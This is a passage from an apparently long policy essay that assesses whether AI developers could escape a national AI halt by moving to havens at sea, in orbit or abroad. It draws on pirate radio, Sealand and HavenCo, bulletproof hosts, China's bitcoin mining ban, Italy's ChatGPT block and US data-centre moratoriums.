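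Fuel would be the main difficulty. The 100,000 chips in the earlier examples need about 130 megawatts, slightly more than all the engines of the liner *Queen Mary 2* can generate. Producing that much power at sea all year would take roughly 200,000 tonnes of fuel, nearly twice the cargo of the *Smyrtos*. The ship would depend on regular tanker deliveries, and halting states could sanction those tankers or bar them from their ports. A haven with a power station on land would be simpler.

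### Data centres in orbit

Satellites also get their nationality from a register. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has registered an object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in space. The treaty has no equivalent of the right to board a stateless ship, and a satellite never visits a port. If a haven put a data centre in orbit, other states could not lawfully inspect it without permission.

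Flags of convenience are harder to arrange for satellites than for ships. The 1975 Registration Convention allows only a "launching state" to register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A haven could qualify by buying a launch from a foreign company, but the country that supplied the rocket or launch site would also be a launching state and would share liability for any damage. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. An American company whose satellites are on the US register would therefore remain subject to an American halt.

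The first orbital computing projects were small. In May 2025 a Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites, and in November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

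Moving a large training run into orbit would be conspicuous. Standard data-centre servers for 100,000 chips weigh about 1,600 tonnes. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket carries about 17 tonnes when the company recovers the booster, so the servers alone would take about 94 launches. Starship, its much larger rocket, might need 16. Solar panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 320,000 square metres, or 45 football pitches. The satellites would also need large radiators, because there is no air to carry the heat away. Lighter hardware designed for space would reduce the number of launches, but not the area of panels.

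The United States and China carry out most of the world's rocket launches. If both belonged to a coalition that controlled chips, a company trying to escape into orbit would have trouble getting either chips or rockets. After a US-only halt, China could launch its own data centres, but it could also build them on land.

### What AI companies need from halting states

Port inspections work because ships keep returning to port. A container ship may enter dozens of ports a year, and each visit gives a government a chance to detain it. An AI data centre needs chips, cables, customers and payments from abroad, but it needs some of these more often than others.

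A haven needs chips most, but only every few years. Whoever controls the supply can set conditions before delivery but has much less influence afterwards, like a port dealing with a ship that calls once and then stays at sea for five years. Sellers could regain some of that influence if the chips needed regular permission to keep working. Without this, a coalition could stop a haven from growing but could not easily inspect what the haven already had.

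Cables are a weaker point of control. A haven that serves foreign users needs good connections, and other countries could refuse to let its cables land. But training a model needs far less traffic with the outside world, so refusing cables would hinder training less.

Selling AI services to foreign customers is the closest equivalent to a port call, because it brings a company into regular contact with users in other countries. A halting state could apply the shipping rule of "no more favourable treatment" and ban any model that its own companies would not be allowed to run, wherever the model comes from. The wider sales ban discussed earlier, which punishes a company for training abroad, goes further than port inspectors usually do. Control over payments gives governments similar power over companies that sell to foreigners. Neither sales bans nor payment controls would stop a project that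 a haven's government funds and uses itself, just as European port inspectors have no power over a tanker that sails only between Russia and India.

If only Europe halted AI, it could use access to its customers and payments as leverage, but it would not control chips. It could make foreign AI companies that want European revenue follow its rules, roughly as port inspections make Liberian-flagged ships follow shipping rules. If only the US halted AI, it would also have some control over chips, but China could supply a second network of chips, customers and banks, as the buyers of Russian oil did for the shadow fleet. A coalition that controlled chips would leave much less room for a second network. It would still be vulnerable through its own idle hardware, which could end up in a haven much as unwanted old tankers ended up in the shadow fleet.

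## Case histories of pirate radio and data havens

European governments first tried to silence pirate radio stations on ships and abandoned sea forts in the 1960s. Warships had no right then to board a pirate radio ship on the high seas, but governments shut most of the stations down by making it a crime to help them from land. Entrepreneurs later tried to put computers beyond the law in much the same way, once on one of the same forts, and failed. But some illegal websites, betting companies and computer hosts have lasted for years, usually in ordinary buildings on land.

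### Cutting off the radio ships

In the mid-1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio in Britain. When Radio Caroline started broadcasting from a ship in 1964, listeners were getting about an hour of pop music a week, according to the BBC's *The final days of the pop pirates*. Other stations followed, anchoring just outside Britain's three-mile territorial limit and selling advertising to companies on shore. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) cites an estimate that one of them, Radio London, took more than £1 million from advertisers in 1966.

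A radio ship could stay outside the limit for years, but its crew needed food, fuel, spare parts, new records and someone to sell the advertising. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts transmitted from Stations outside National Territories* (1965) targeted that support. Each member had to make it an offence to run such a station or knowingly help one. Help included providing or repairing equipment, delivering supplies, carrying people or goods, producing programmes and handling advertising. A state had to punish anyone who did these things on its territory, and its own nationals if they did them at sea. Helping people or ships in distress was not an offence, and a state could exempt performers who had worked elsewhere than on the station.

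Britain put these rules into law with the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*. The act banned British subjects from working as broadcasters on foreign ships on the high seas. It also banned anyone in Britain from supplying a station with a transmitter, records or food for the crew, and from publishing its programme times. The act treated advertising as taking place wherever people received the broadcast, so in principle a foreign advertiser could commit an offence in Britain without going there. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. The act did not authorise anyone to board a foreign ship on the high seas.

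Most stations closed before the law took effect at midnight on 14 August 1967. Radio 355 shut down on 6 August because its contract with Wijsmuller, the Dutch company that crewed and serviced its ship, was about to expire and did not seem worth renewing. This account comes from the Pirate Radio Hall of Fame's *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven*. Only Radio Caroline, which had two ships, kept broadcasting, according to The National Archives.

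Caroline survived because the Netherlands had not ratified the European agreement, and a foreign crew with supplies from a Dutch port broke no British law. *Pirate Stations Close* (Press, 1967) reported two days after the deadline that Caroline would retreat to Dutch waters. But its suppliers could still stop it. In March 1968, boarding parties took over both ships, and tugs towed them to the Netherlands because Caroline had not paid Wijsmuller's bills.

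Countries were slow to ratify the agreement. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Denmark did so in 1965, Belgium in 1967, France in 1968 and West Germany in 1970. Meanwhile the Netherlands became a haven for radio ships. By 1974 four worked from there, including a revived Caroline, and only one was Dutch. The Pirate Radio Hall of Fame's *August 1974* explains that the Belgian owner of another, Radio Atlantis, did business through the Netherlands because Belgium had banned offshore radio in 1962. A Dutch ban took effect in 1974, and Radio Atlantis and the Dutch station, Radio Veronica, closed on 31 August.

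Governments tolerated the stations until people got hurt or nearly did. In Britain, opinion turned in 1966 after one radio entrepreneur shot another dead in a dispute over a station on a sea fort. Harris (1977), in *Broadcasting From The High Seas*, attributes the Dutch government's change of mind to a rivalry between two stations that ended in a night-time bomb attack on a ship. A state outside the shutdown might likewise host AI projects until one caused a serious incident, and by then it could be too late.

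Despite the laws, Radio Caroline kept broadcasting from ships, with interruptions, for about two decades after 1967. For governments that wanted orderly airwaves, one surviving station out of many was still a success. The laws may be only part of the reason the others stayed away, because the BBC launched its own pop station, Radio 1, six weeks after the British ban and took over much of their audience.

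### The *Sarah* and its Sealand flag

In July 1987 Allan Weiner, an American radio engineer, began broadcasting without a licence from the *Sarah*, a Honduran-registered ship anchored four and a half miles off Long Island. The Coast Guard boarded the ship within a week. Prosecutors deferred the charges after Weiner promised not to resume broadcasting.

Weiner then registered the ship with Sealand, a former British gun platform in the North Sea whose owner had declared it an independent country. The FCC's *In re Application of Weiner Broadcasting Company* (1992) reports that Weiner gave free advertising time in return. Neither Britain nor the United States recognised Sealand's ship register, and Weiner had not checked whether they did. In August 1988 Weiner again promised prosecutors that there would be no broadcasts. In early October Weiner sold the ship to an English company, keeping an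 option to buy it back within five years for the same price plus interest.

Broadcasts resumed on 15 October, according to offshoreradio.info's *M.V. Sarah*, and a federal judge ordered them to stop on 17 October. Grimmelmann puts the delivery of the order to the ship within three days of the first broadcast. (One passage of Grimmelmann's paper gives the year as 1998, but the court and the FCC both confirm that it was 1988.)

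The Sealand flag made no difference to the result. In *United States v. Weiner* (1988), a federal district judge in Massachusetts held that American radio law applied to any transmission received in the United States, wherever it started. The judge added that the *Sarah* was an American vessel anyway, because its owners had also registered it in Maine. Bender (1988), in *The Case of The SARAH*, argued that no American or international law authorised the seizure of a foreign-registered ship, and urged Congress to copy parts of the British act. An order against the people behind the station was enough to stop Weiner, an American with a career in American radio, so the government did not need to seize the ship.

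### HavenCo's plan

Regulators worried about data havens long before anyone tried to build one at sea. In the 1970s several countries passed privacy laws that applied to databases within their borders, and some companies responded by shipping computers and tapes to places with looser rules. Governments then restricted the transfers, as the European Union did for personal data in 1995. A country that joined a shutdown could similarly ban sending model weights abroad, but it would have to detect the transfers to enforce the ban.

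By the 1990s some programmers saw data havens as a way to protect free speech from governments. Two of them, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 at a conference in Anguilla, a Caribbean island where Hastings had gone to work on online gambling. Anguilla disappointed them because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could close a company. They considered building an island off San Diego before choosing Sealand.

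Sealand is a platform of about 37 by 15 metres on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army major, had run a pirate station on another fort until a British court ruled that the fort was inside territorial waters. He moved to this platform, which was further out, and declared it a principality in September 1967. The Ministry of Defence offered him £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. A year later a judge dismissed firearms charges because Parliament had not extended the firearms law that far out to sea. The judge did not rule that Sealand was independent, although its supporters often claim so. Officials then decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and that nothing justified using force. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles, which put Sealand inside them.

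HavenCo launched in June 2000, with a cover story in *Wired*. It offered to keep customers' computers on the platform, out of reach of foreign courts. It expected most customers to be companies that wanted to protect their records from subpoenas, but it also welcomed casinos, legal pornography and anonymous payment systems. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and money laundering. The founders projected that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

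HavenCo's founders promised guards with heavy machine guns and machine rooms full of nitrogen, which intruders could enter only with breathing gear. They also planned connections to several countries in case Britain cut one. If Britain imposed its law on Sealand, HavenCo would operate as an ordinary British hosting company.

### What HavenCo actually had

Much of this never existed. There was no nitrogen, and the concrete leg that HavenCo closed to visitors was never full of servers. The platform had to generate its own electricity, and staff brought in all the equipment by inflatable boat. The fibre-optic link to England was late, and the company providing service over it then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. HavenCo's satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, so copying the one-terabyte AI model in the earlier example over it would take about two years.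 Attackers could take the service down for days by flooding the network with traffic.

HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that its hosting cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. Revenue covered the daily bills but not the large payments HavenCo owed to the Bates family.

Roy's son Michael, who by then ruled Sealand, at first accepted delays in these payments. Then an adviser to the family began to interfere in technical decisions and worried that HavenCo was damaging Sealand's reputation. In May 2002 an entrepreneur asked to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission, using legally bought DVDs and showing each copy to one viewer at a time. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act. Lackey later complained that Sealand restricted HavenCo more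 than the United States would restrict an internet provider.

In November 2002 Lackey agreed to hand HavenCo over to Sealand in return for repayment of the company's debts and a continuing role selling its services. Lackey says the Bates family broke the agreement within days, locked him out and kept his own computers. He claimed that Sealand owed $220,000 and called the company "effectively 'nationalized'". Michael Bates disputes this account and says he also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing for it.

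People give different dates for HavenCo's end because it failed in stages. Sealand took over in 2002, Lackey made the failure public in August 2003, and the website went offline in 2008. By then the company had banned copyright infringement and pornography illegal in the EU.

### Why it failed

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu presented HavenCo's failure as a victory for national governments, which control the banks and other businesses a haven depends on. Grimmelmann thinks this is true but incomplete, because HavenCo also suffered from weak demand and the lack of any reliable law on Sealand.

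Demand was weak because owners who moved their data abroad were still subject to the courts at home. If a company in New York stores its email on Sealand, a New York court can still order it to hand the email over, and can jail its managers if they refuse. To escape, the managers and the business would have to leave too. But gambling companies that wanted to take payments in a country generally had to incorporate there, and they then usually hosted their sites there as well. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks".

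Customers who didn't need HavenCo had cheaper choices. A site that was illegal in one rich country was often legal in another. The Tibetan government in exile, one of HavenCo's few publicly known customers, later used a host in Arkansas. Criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards, and people who shared music illegally used their own computers.

HavenCo's remaining problem was its landlord, Sealand. It had chosen Sealand because Sealand had almost no law, so when the two fell out, no independent court could protect HavenCo's contract or its machines. Under Sealand's constitution, the prince had the final say over any tribunal. Grimmelmann writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* that any business depends on the rule of law where it operates.

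Sealand was also too weak to protect anyone. Its security chief relied on Britain to keep other powers away, and when the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only person on board. Britain left Sealand alone because Sealand was mostly harmless. Lackey once told an audience that if Osama bin Laden were there, the United States would destroy it within minutes.

An AI developer looking for a haven must choose between a tiny host that cannot resist pressure from a large state and a host strong enough to resist, which could also take over the project. The incentive to do so would be far greater than on Sealand, because the government could seize a powerful model as well as the servers. The risk of a takeover would keep some developers at home. It might worry the halting states even more, since a company that fled to sell a commercial service could end up supplying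 a foreign army.

HavenCo's failure is weak evidence that data havens cannot work. It was a badly run start-up that launched just as the internet bubble burst, and many start-ups that were not trying to escape any country's laws failed at the same time.

### Moves that worked for years

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website that helps people find and share copyrighted films and music, announced in 2007 that it wanted to buy Sealand. It raised just over $20,000 from supporters, far short of the asking price, and the talks failed. The site turned out not to need a country, because it holds only an index and the films are on its users' computers. Swedish police had seized its servers in May 2006, but the site was back online within three days. A court convicted four people connected with the site in 2009, but others kept it running, later on rented machines in several countries. Another raid in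 December 2014 took it offline for about seven weeks, but it was still running ten years later. The site outlasted its founders' convictions because it had become so small and easy to copy that it no longer depended on them.

Offshore betting companies had more to lose, because they needed customers' money. Antigua began licensing online betting in the 1990s, and Americans soon became its main customers. Jay Cohen, an American who ran one of these companies, went home to fight criminal charges and received a 21-month prison sentence in 2000. His partners stayed in Antigua, and their business carried on.

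Because Antigua was a real state, it could also complain to the World Trade Organization, which Sealand could not. It did so in 2003, arguing that American restrictions on foreign betting sites broke trade rules. The final ruling, in April 2005, accepted that a country may ban gambling to protect public morals. But it found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and American companies alike, because American law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races online. The United States kept its restrictions even after arbitrators in 2007 allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, far less than the $3.4 billion it had asked for.

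The more effective American measure was a 2006 law that barred payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, a large online poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking American customers, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Other companies stayed in the market and found ways round the payment ban. A halt on AI services would probably also drive out companies with shareholders and reputations to protect, and leave part of the market to companies without them. Antigua's case also suggests that a ban on foreign AI services is easier to defend if domestic companies face the same ban.

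### Hosts that ignore the police

Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, rent servers to criminals and deliberately ignore complaints and takedown requests. Their safety depends much more on the attitude of the local government than on physical protection. CyberBunker operated several storeys underground in a former military bunker in western Germany until German police raided it in 2019, and a court later jailed its operators. Hosts in Russia have generally been safer, provided they leave Russian targets alone.

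Western governments have therefore tried to cut these hosts off from suppliers. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers in February 2025 and another, Media Land, in November. In July, the United States also sanctioned Aeza Group, which then began moving its internet addresses to a company registered in Britain. The US Treasury sanctioned that company four months later. Sanctions raise the cost of this business, but a host can replace a front company or a block of addresses much faster than governments can identify the new one.

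Earlier takedowns show the same pattern of a sharp fall and a quick recovery. In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, but returned to its old level within about four months.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge led by Anh Vu studied a larger operation, which began in December 2022, when police in several countries seized websites that let customers pay to flood a target with internet traffic. About half of the sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. A second round of seizures had little effect on the number of attacks.

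These precedents suggest that a copied AI model would be hard to shut down. A single cabinet of chips can run a leading model, and a host that already ignores the police could rent that cabinet to criminals. If police seized it, the host could have another copy of the weights running elsewhere the same day, as long as it could find more chips. A large training project could not recover this way, because it would need another 100,000 chips and another building with enough power.

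### What the survivors had

The cases differ in how much protection they had and how easily they could replace what they lost:

| Case | Protection from a real state | Equipment | Could governments reach the people in charge? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most British radio stations | None after August 1967 | A ship, with constant supplies | Yes | Closed by the deadline |
| Radio Caroline | Netherlands until 1974 | A ship, with constant supplies | Partly | On and off the air for about two decades |
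| The *Sarah* | None | A ship, with constant supplies | Yes | Stopped within days |
| HavenCo | None | A few servers on one platform | Partly | Failed within about three years |
| The Pirate Bay | None | Very little, easy to replace | Yes, but others took over | Survived |
| Antiguan betting sites | Antigua | Ordinary servers | Only those who left Antigua | Survived, with fewer customers |
| Russian bulletproof hosts | Russia, in practice | Ordinary servers, easy to replace | Rarely | Many still operating |

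Only the Russian hosts, among the survivors, had every advantage. The Pirate Bay had no state protecting it but made up for this by needing almost no equipment. The Antiguan companies had a state's protection but remained vulnerable through payments. The operations that failed fastest had neither a willing state nor parts they could quickly replace, and governments could usually find and punish the people running them.

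Seven cases are too few to support a statistical rule. They are also famous cases, often because the owners sought publicity or the police caught them. A company that moved a forbidden business abroad without attracting attention would not appear in the table, so these histories probably understate how often such moves succeed. But none of these businesses needed anything like the chips and electricity of a large training run, so they are poor guides to how easily a leading AI developer could leave.

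The radio laws are the closest precedent for what a halting state could do to such a developer. Some proposed AI treaties contain a similar duty not to assist, which would bar people and companies in halting states from supplying a banned project with chips, repairs, staff, cloud services or payments. How much this would harm the project depends on who else can supply it. If only the EU halted, an American developer could easily do without most European suppliers, just as Caroline did without British ones while Dutch ports stayed open. If only the US halted, a company that fled would lose its American chips, engineers and investors, and China would be the only large state able to replace many of them.

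A coalition that controlled chips would leave a developer in roughly the position of the radio ships after 1974, with no convenient supplier left. Radio Caroline showed that one stubborn operator can continue even then, but it needed only an old ship, a transmitter and some records. A developer training a new model would need a large stock of chips, bought, smuggled or stolen before the coalition closed the supply.

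## Bans on computing in one place

Governments have also banned industrial-scale computing. China had recently hosted almost half of the world's bitcoin mining when it outlawed the activity in June 2021, and total mining capacity worldwide recovered in about six months. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, many users started looking for ways around the block on the first working day after it began. American states and towns turned away a growing number of data centres in 2026, but there is little evidence yet of where those projects went.

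### How bitcoin mining left China

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world, called miners, guess numbers until one meets a set condition. The first to find such a number adds a batch of transactions to the shared record and earns new coins for its owner. Mining capacity is usually measured in guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

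Bitcoin miners look for cheap electricity, and many in China were used to moving for it. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) tracks their yearly migration within the country. During the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower is cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. China's share of world mining was already shrinking before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021.

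*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's Bitcoin mining capacity fell by 38% in June 2021. According to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022), capacity reached its lowest point, 57 EH/s, on 27 June, recovered to 194 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, by 21 December, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

The United States and Kazakhstan gained most at first:

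| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | About 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

Much of the early gain in other countries' shares came from China dropping out of the total. Removing China's 46% would raise the American share from 16.8% to 31% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%, even if no other country added machines. Absolute capacity is better evidence of growth, and American capacity rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January.

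Bitcoin's design encouraged this. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines take part, so when 38% of capacity disappears, each remaining machine soon earns about 60% more coins. An AI halt could similarly benefit foreign suppliers if customers in halting states are still allowed to buy from them. They gain much less if the halt also bans those purchases.

The leakage rate was probably below the nearly 100% that the recovery in the world total suggests. Capacity outside China must have grown by about as much as Chinese capacity fell, but American capacity had already grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, so some of the later growth would have happened without the ban. China would probably have added machines too, so the ban cut Chinese mining by more than the drop from its old level.

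The ban may have increased the pollution from mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that bitcoin's environmental footprint got worse after miners left China. A government that halts AI to cut emissions could likewise increase them if the work moves to a country with dirtier electricity.

### How researchers locate the machines

Anyone can estimate bitcoin's total capacity from how fast miners add to the public record, but the record does not show where the miners are. The Cambridge researchers get locations from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the reward. Each pool uses its members' internet addresses to work out which countries they are in, then sends Cambridge the total capacity for each country. The pools that took part had only 32–38% of world capacity, and most had been based in China, according to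 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*.

Miners can also hide their location by using a virtual private network (VPN) or proxy server, which passes their traffic through a computer somewhere else. A machine in Sichuan can then appear to be in Dublin. In August 2021 the data put 4.7% of world mining in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

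Proxies probably also explain why China's reported capacity was zero in July and August 2021 and then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign proxies and then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. If so, some of the machines that seemed to have moved abroad that summer had not left China.

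An inspector would have the same difficulty with rented AI chips, because a customer's internet address is poor evidence of where the customer is. The location of a large AI data centre is much easier to check, since satellites can photograph the building and the power company knows how much electricity it uses.

### What became of the hosts and the hidden miners

Kazakhstan's boom was short, with capacity peaking at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop work for a time. The government raised taxes on mining and began pursuing unregistered miners. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that it later rationed miners' electricity and made them sell coins through the country's financial centre. By the third quarter of 2026, Kazakhstan had 15 EH/s, less than 2% of the world total, and had dropped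 out of the top ten. The government has since issued a decree offering miners tax exemptions.

Other hosts have also become less willing to take miners. Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025, and Norway turned against new mining sites that year. Russia at first gained less mining than its cheap energy and closeness to China would suggest, perhaps because its central bank was lobbying to outlaw it. None of this reduced world mining for long, because miners needed only a few willing hosts at a time. But a host with a weak grid can become reluctant within months, and an AI developer would have more to lose from such a reversal than a miner, because its data centre takes years to build.

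Mining also continued in China, where covert miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that China had 14% of world mining at the end of October 2025, and attributes the revival to cheap power and a data centre building boom in some provinces. Philpot puts the share at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s. That is nearly four times the capacity that reappeared in September 2021, although newer machines make many more guesses for the same electricity. Enforcement has had some effect. ForkLog links a small dip in early 2026 to police raids in Xinjiang the previous December, and China's capacity was 8% lower than a year earlier.

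The newer figures come from a different method, so comparing them with Cambridge's shares is risky. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners. Luxor combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of its software, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. Luxor gives the United States 36.7% of world mining in 2026. A survey of mining companies in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* gives it 75.4%, which the school thinks is too high because American companies were especially keen to take part. The survey may also miss people who mine illegally, since they have good reason not to answer.

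A ban can also fail if the government keeps doing what it forbids others to do. Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Luxor's estimate of the country's mining capacity rose from 5 to 6 EH/s. Philpot reports that the state runs most of the machines, and that police pursue private miners who draw power from the residential grid. A government could likewise forbid companies to train AI models but keep training them in its own laboratories. Other members of a partial shutdown would then have to inspect state facilities as well as private ones.

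### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on the grounds that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train it. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared how activity changed in each country after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Relative to the change in Austria and France, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a software release on the first two working days, and then recovered.

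The 50% fall amounts to only about a dozen people a day, because about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day and the sample contained fewer than 1,000 Italians with a listed organisation. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

The same economists replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They expanded the sample to more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. Instead of the earlier 50% fall, they found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to fix. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems.

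A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find that losing ChatGPT lowered Italian programmers' output, by 6.4%. It covered 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. The researchers argue that four days is too short to see the effect, because software projects go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

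Many Italians tried to get round the block. On the first working day, searches for VPNs were 52 points higher, on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest, than the pattern in other EU countries would predict. Over the week, they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. These figures are better evidence of interest than of success, because Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices.

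Bonabi and colleagues found that output stayed lower for weeks, which should not have happened if almost everyone had found a way round the block. The block therefore probably stopped many ordinary users, even though it was easy to evade. Stopping them would help a halt meant to reduce total AI use, but not one meant to stop a few determined criminals.

The episode provides evidence about users but little about developers. OpenAI did not need to move chips, weights or staff, because Italy's order did not touch the computers that ran the model abroad. It could also comply easily by changing how it handled privacy. Complying with a halt would mean withdrawing the product, so OpenAI's quick cooperation is weak evidence that developers would cooperate with one. Avoiding the restriction was also simpler for users in 2023, who needed only a browser and a VPN, than it would be for a European developer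 renting thousands of foreign chips, who would have to sign a contract and make large payments that a government could trace.

### American limits on data centres

In July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause construction of new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts a year, during which the state will study how data centres affect energy demand and require them to pay more for power or supply their own. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that another 127 American jurisdictions had similar pauses, and cites an Embold Research survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centre construction in their area, up from 42% the previous summer.

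Local opposition had already affected many projects. Korolov cites a count by the research group Data Center Watch of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. The $130 billion does not measure how much building moved elsewhere, because a delayed project may still go ahead on the same site, and a company may have been considering several sites for a single data centre.

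Claims about where the projects will go are mostly predictions. *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that large technology companies may look to Latin America. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (Bennett, 2026) reports that after New York's announcement, Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards". Better evidence of relocation would be a company that gave up an American site, built a similar one abroad and would not have built the foreign one otherwise. Data centers typically take two to three years to build, so few such cases could exist by December 2026 even if many companies had decided to leave.

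Most displaced projects would also probably stay in the country at first. A company that cannot build in New York can try Pennsylvania or Ohio, where it keeps the same chip suppliers, lenders and federal laws. It might also wait, since a one-year pause would end before a replacement abroad was ready. A national halt would rule out moving to another state, and if it were indefinite, it would also rule out waiting. The response to local limits is therefore likely to understate how much building would go abroad under a US-only halt.

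Philpot reports that Bitcoin companies listed on stock exchanges have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and that some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from it. These companies are already replacing their machines while keeping their land and power connections. An AI developer seeking a haven could look for the same assets abroad. Paraguay, for example, has about 44 EH/s of Bitcoin mining. If its machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, they draw about 880 megawatts, nearly seven times what the 100,000 AI chips in the earlier examples need. However, that power is spread over many sites, and most mining sheds would need extensive rebuilding.

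### Why AI clusters are harder to move

A miner can move one machine at a time, and each starts earning as soon as someone plugs it in. The machines in a training cluster are useful mainly as a group:

| | Bitcoin mining | Training a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful unit | One machine of about 15 kilograms, drawing about 3 kilowatts | Thousands of chips, in servers that each weigh 130 kilograms or more |
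| Cooling | Built-in fans, often in a shed or shipping container | Usually liquid cooling for the newest chips |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between all the chips |
| Sudden power cut | Loses income while the machine is off | Interrupts the whole run, which restarts from its last saved copy |
| Resale | Any miner with cheap power can use an old machine | Buyers exist, but export controls may block a sale |
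| Need for new chips | Old machines earn money while power is cheap enough | Rivals with newer chips soon pull ahead, unless they have stopped too |

Mining machines are small and simple to cool, which helped miners both to leave China and to hide there. Data centres used to need 10 to 25 megawatts, but Korolov reports that some new ones will need 2,000 and that a planned site in Louisiana will need 5,000. Nobody could hide a site that large behind a proxy server. A cabinet running a copied model is much more like a mining machine, and authorities enforcing a ban would probably find it just as hard to detect.

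Power cuts also disrupt AI more than mining. Luxor's chief operating officer, Ethan Vera, told Philpot that miners can switch off instantly when electricity runs short, but the AI sites replacing them cannot yet do so. A country with an unreliable grid may therefore suit miners but not a large training run.

Miners also have an active second-hand market. Mining Store's *Debunking Bitcoin Energy Myths*, a vendor's summary of Cambridge's research, says that owners reuse, resell or recycle 87% of the mining hardware they retire. That figure includes machines that end up as scrap, so it overstates how many are used again. Mining chips cannot train AI models, because their circuits do only one kind of calculation.

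These differences make six months an optimistic estimate of how fast AI work could recover abroad. The share of capacity to be replaced would also differ. To make up for China's 46%, miners elsewhere had to increase their capacity by about 85%. After a US-only halt, the countries with the other 28% of AI compute would have to more than triple theirs. After an EU-only halt, countries outside the EU would have to add only about 5%.

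China also let mining machines leave the country. Chinese companies designed most of the world's mining hardware, so Beijing could have tried to stop exports of new machines and the removal of old ones. It did neither, and miners abroad could buy as many machines as the factories could make. A coalition that controlled chips would restrict both, and neither the mining ban nor the other two cases can show how much activity would move when the hardware is no longer for sale.

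## Chip export controls and Chinese AI companies' move to overseas data centres

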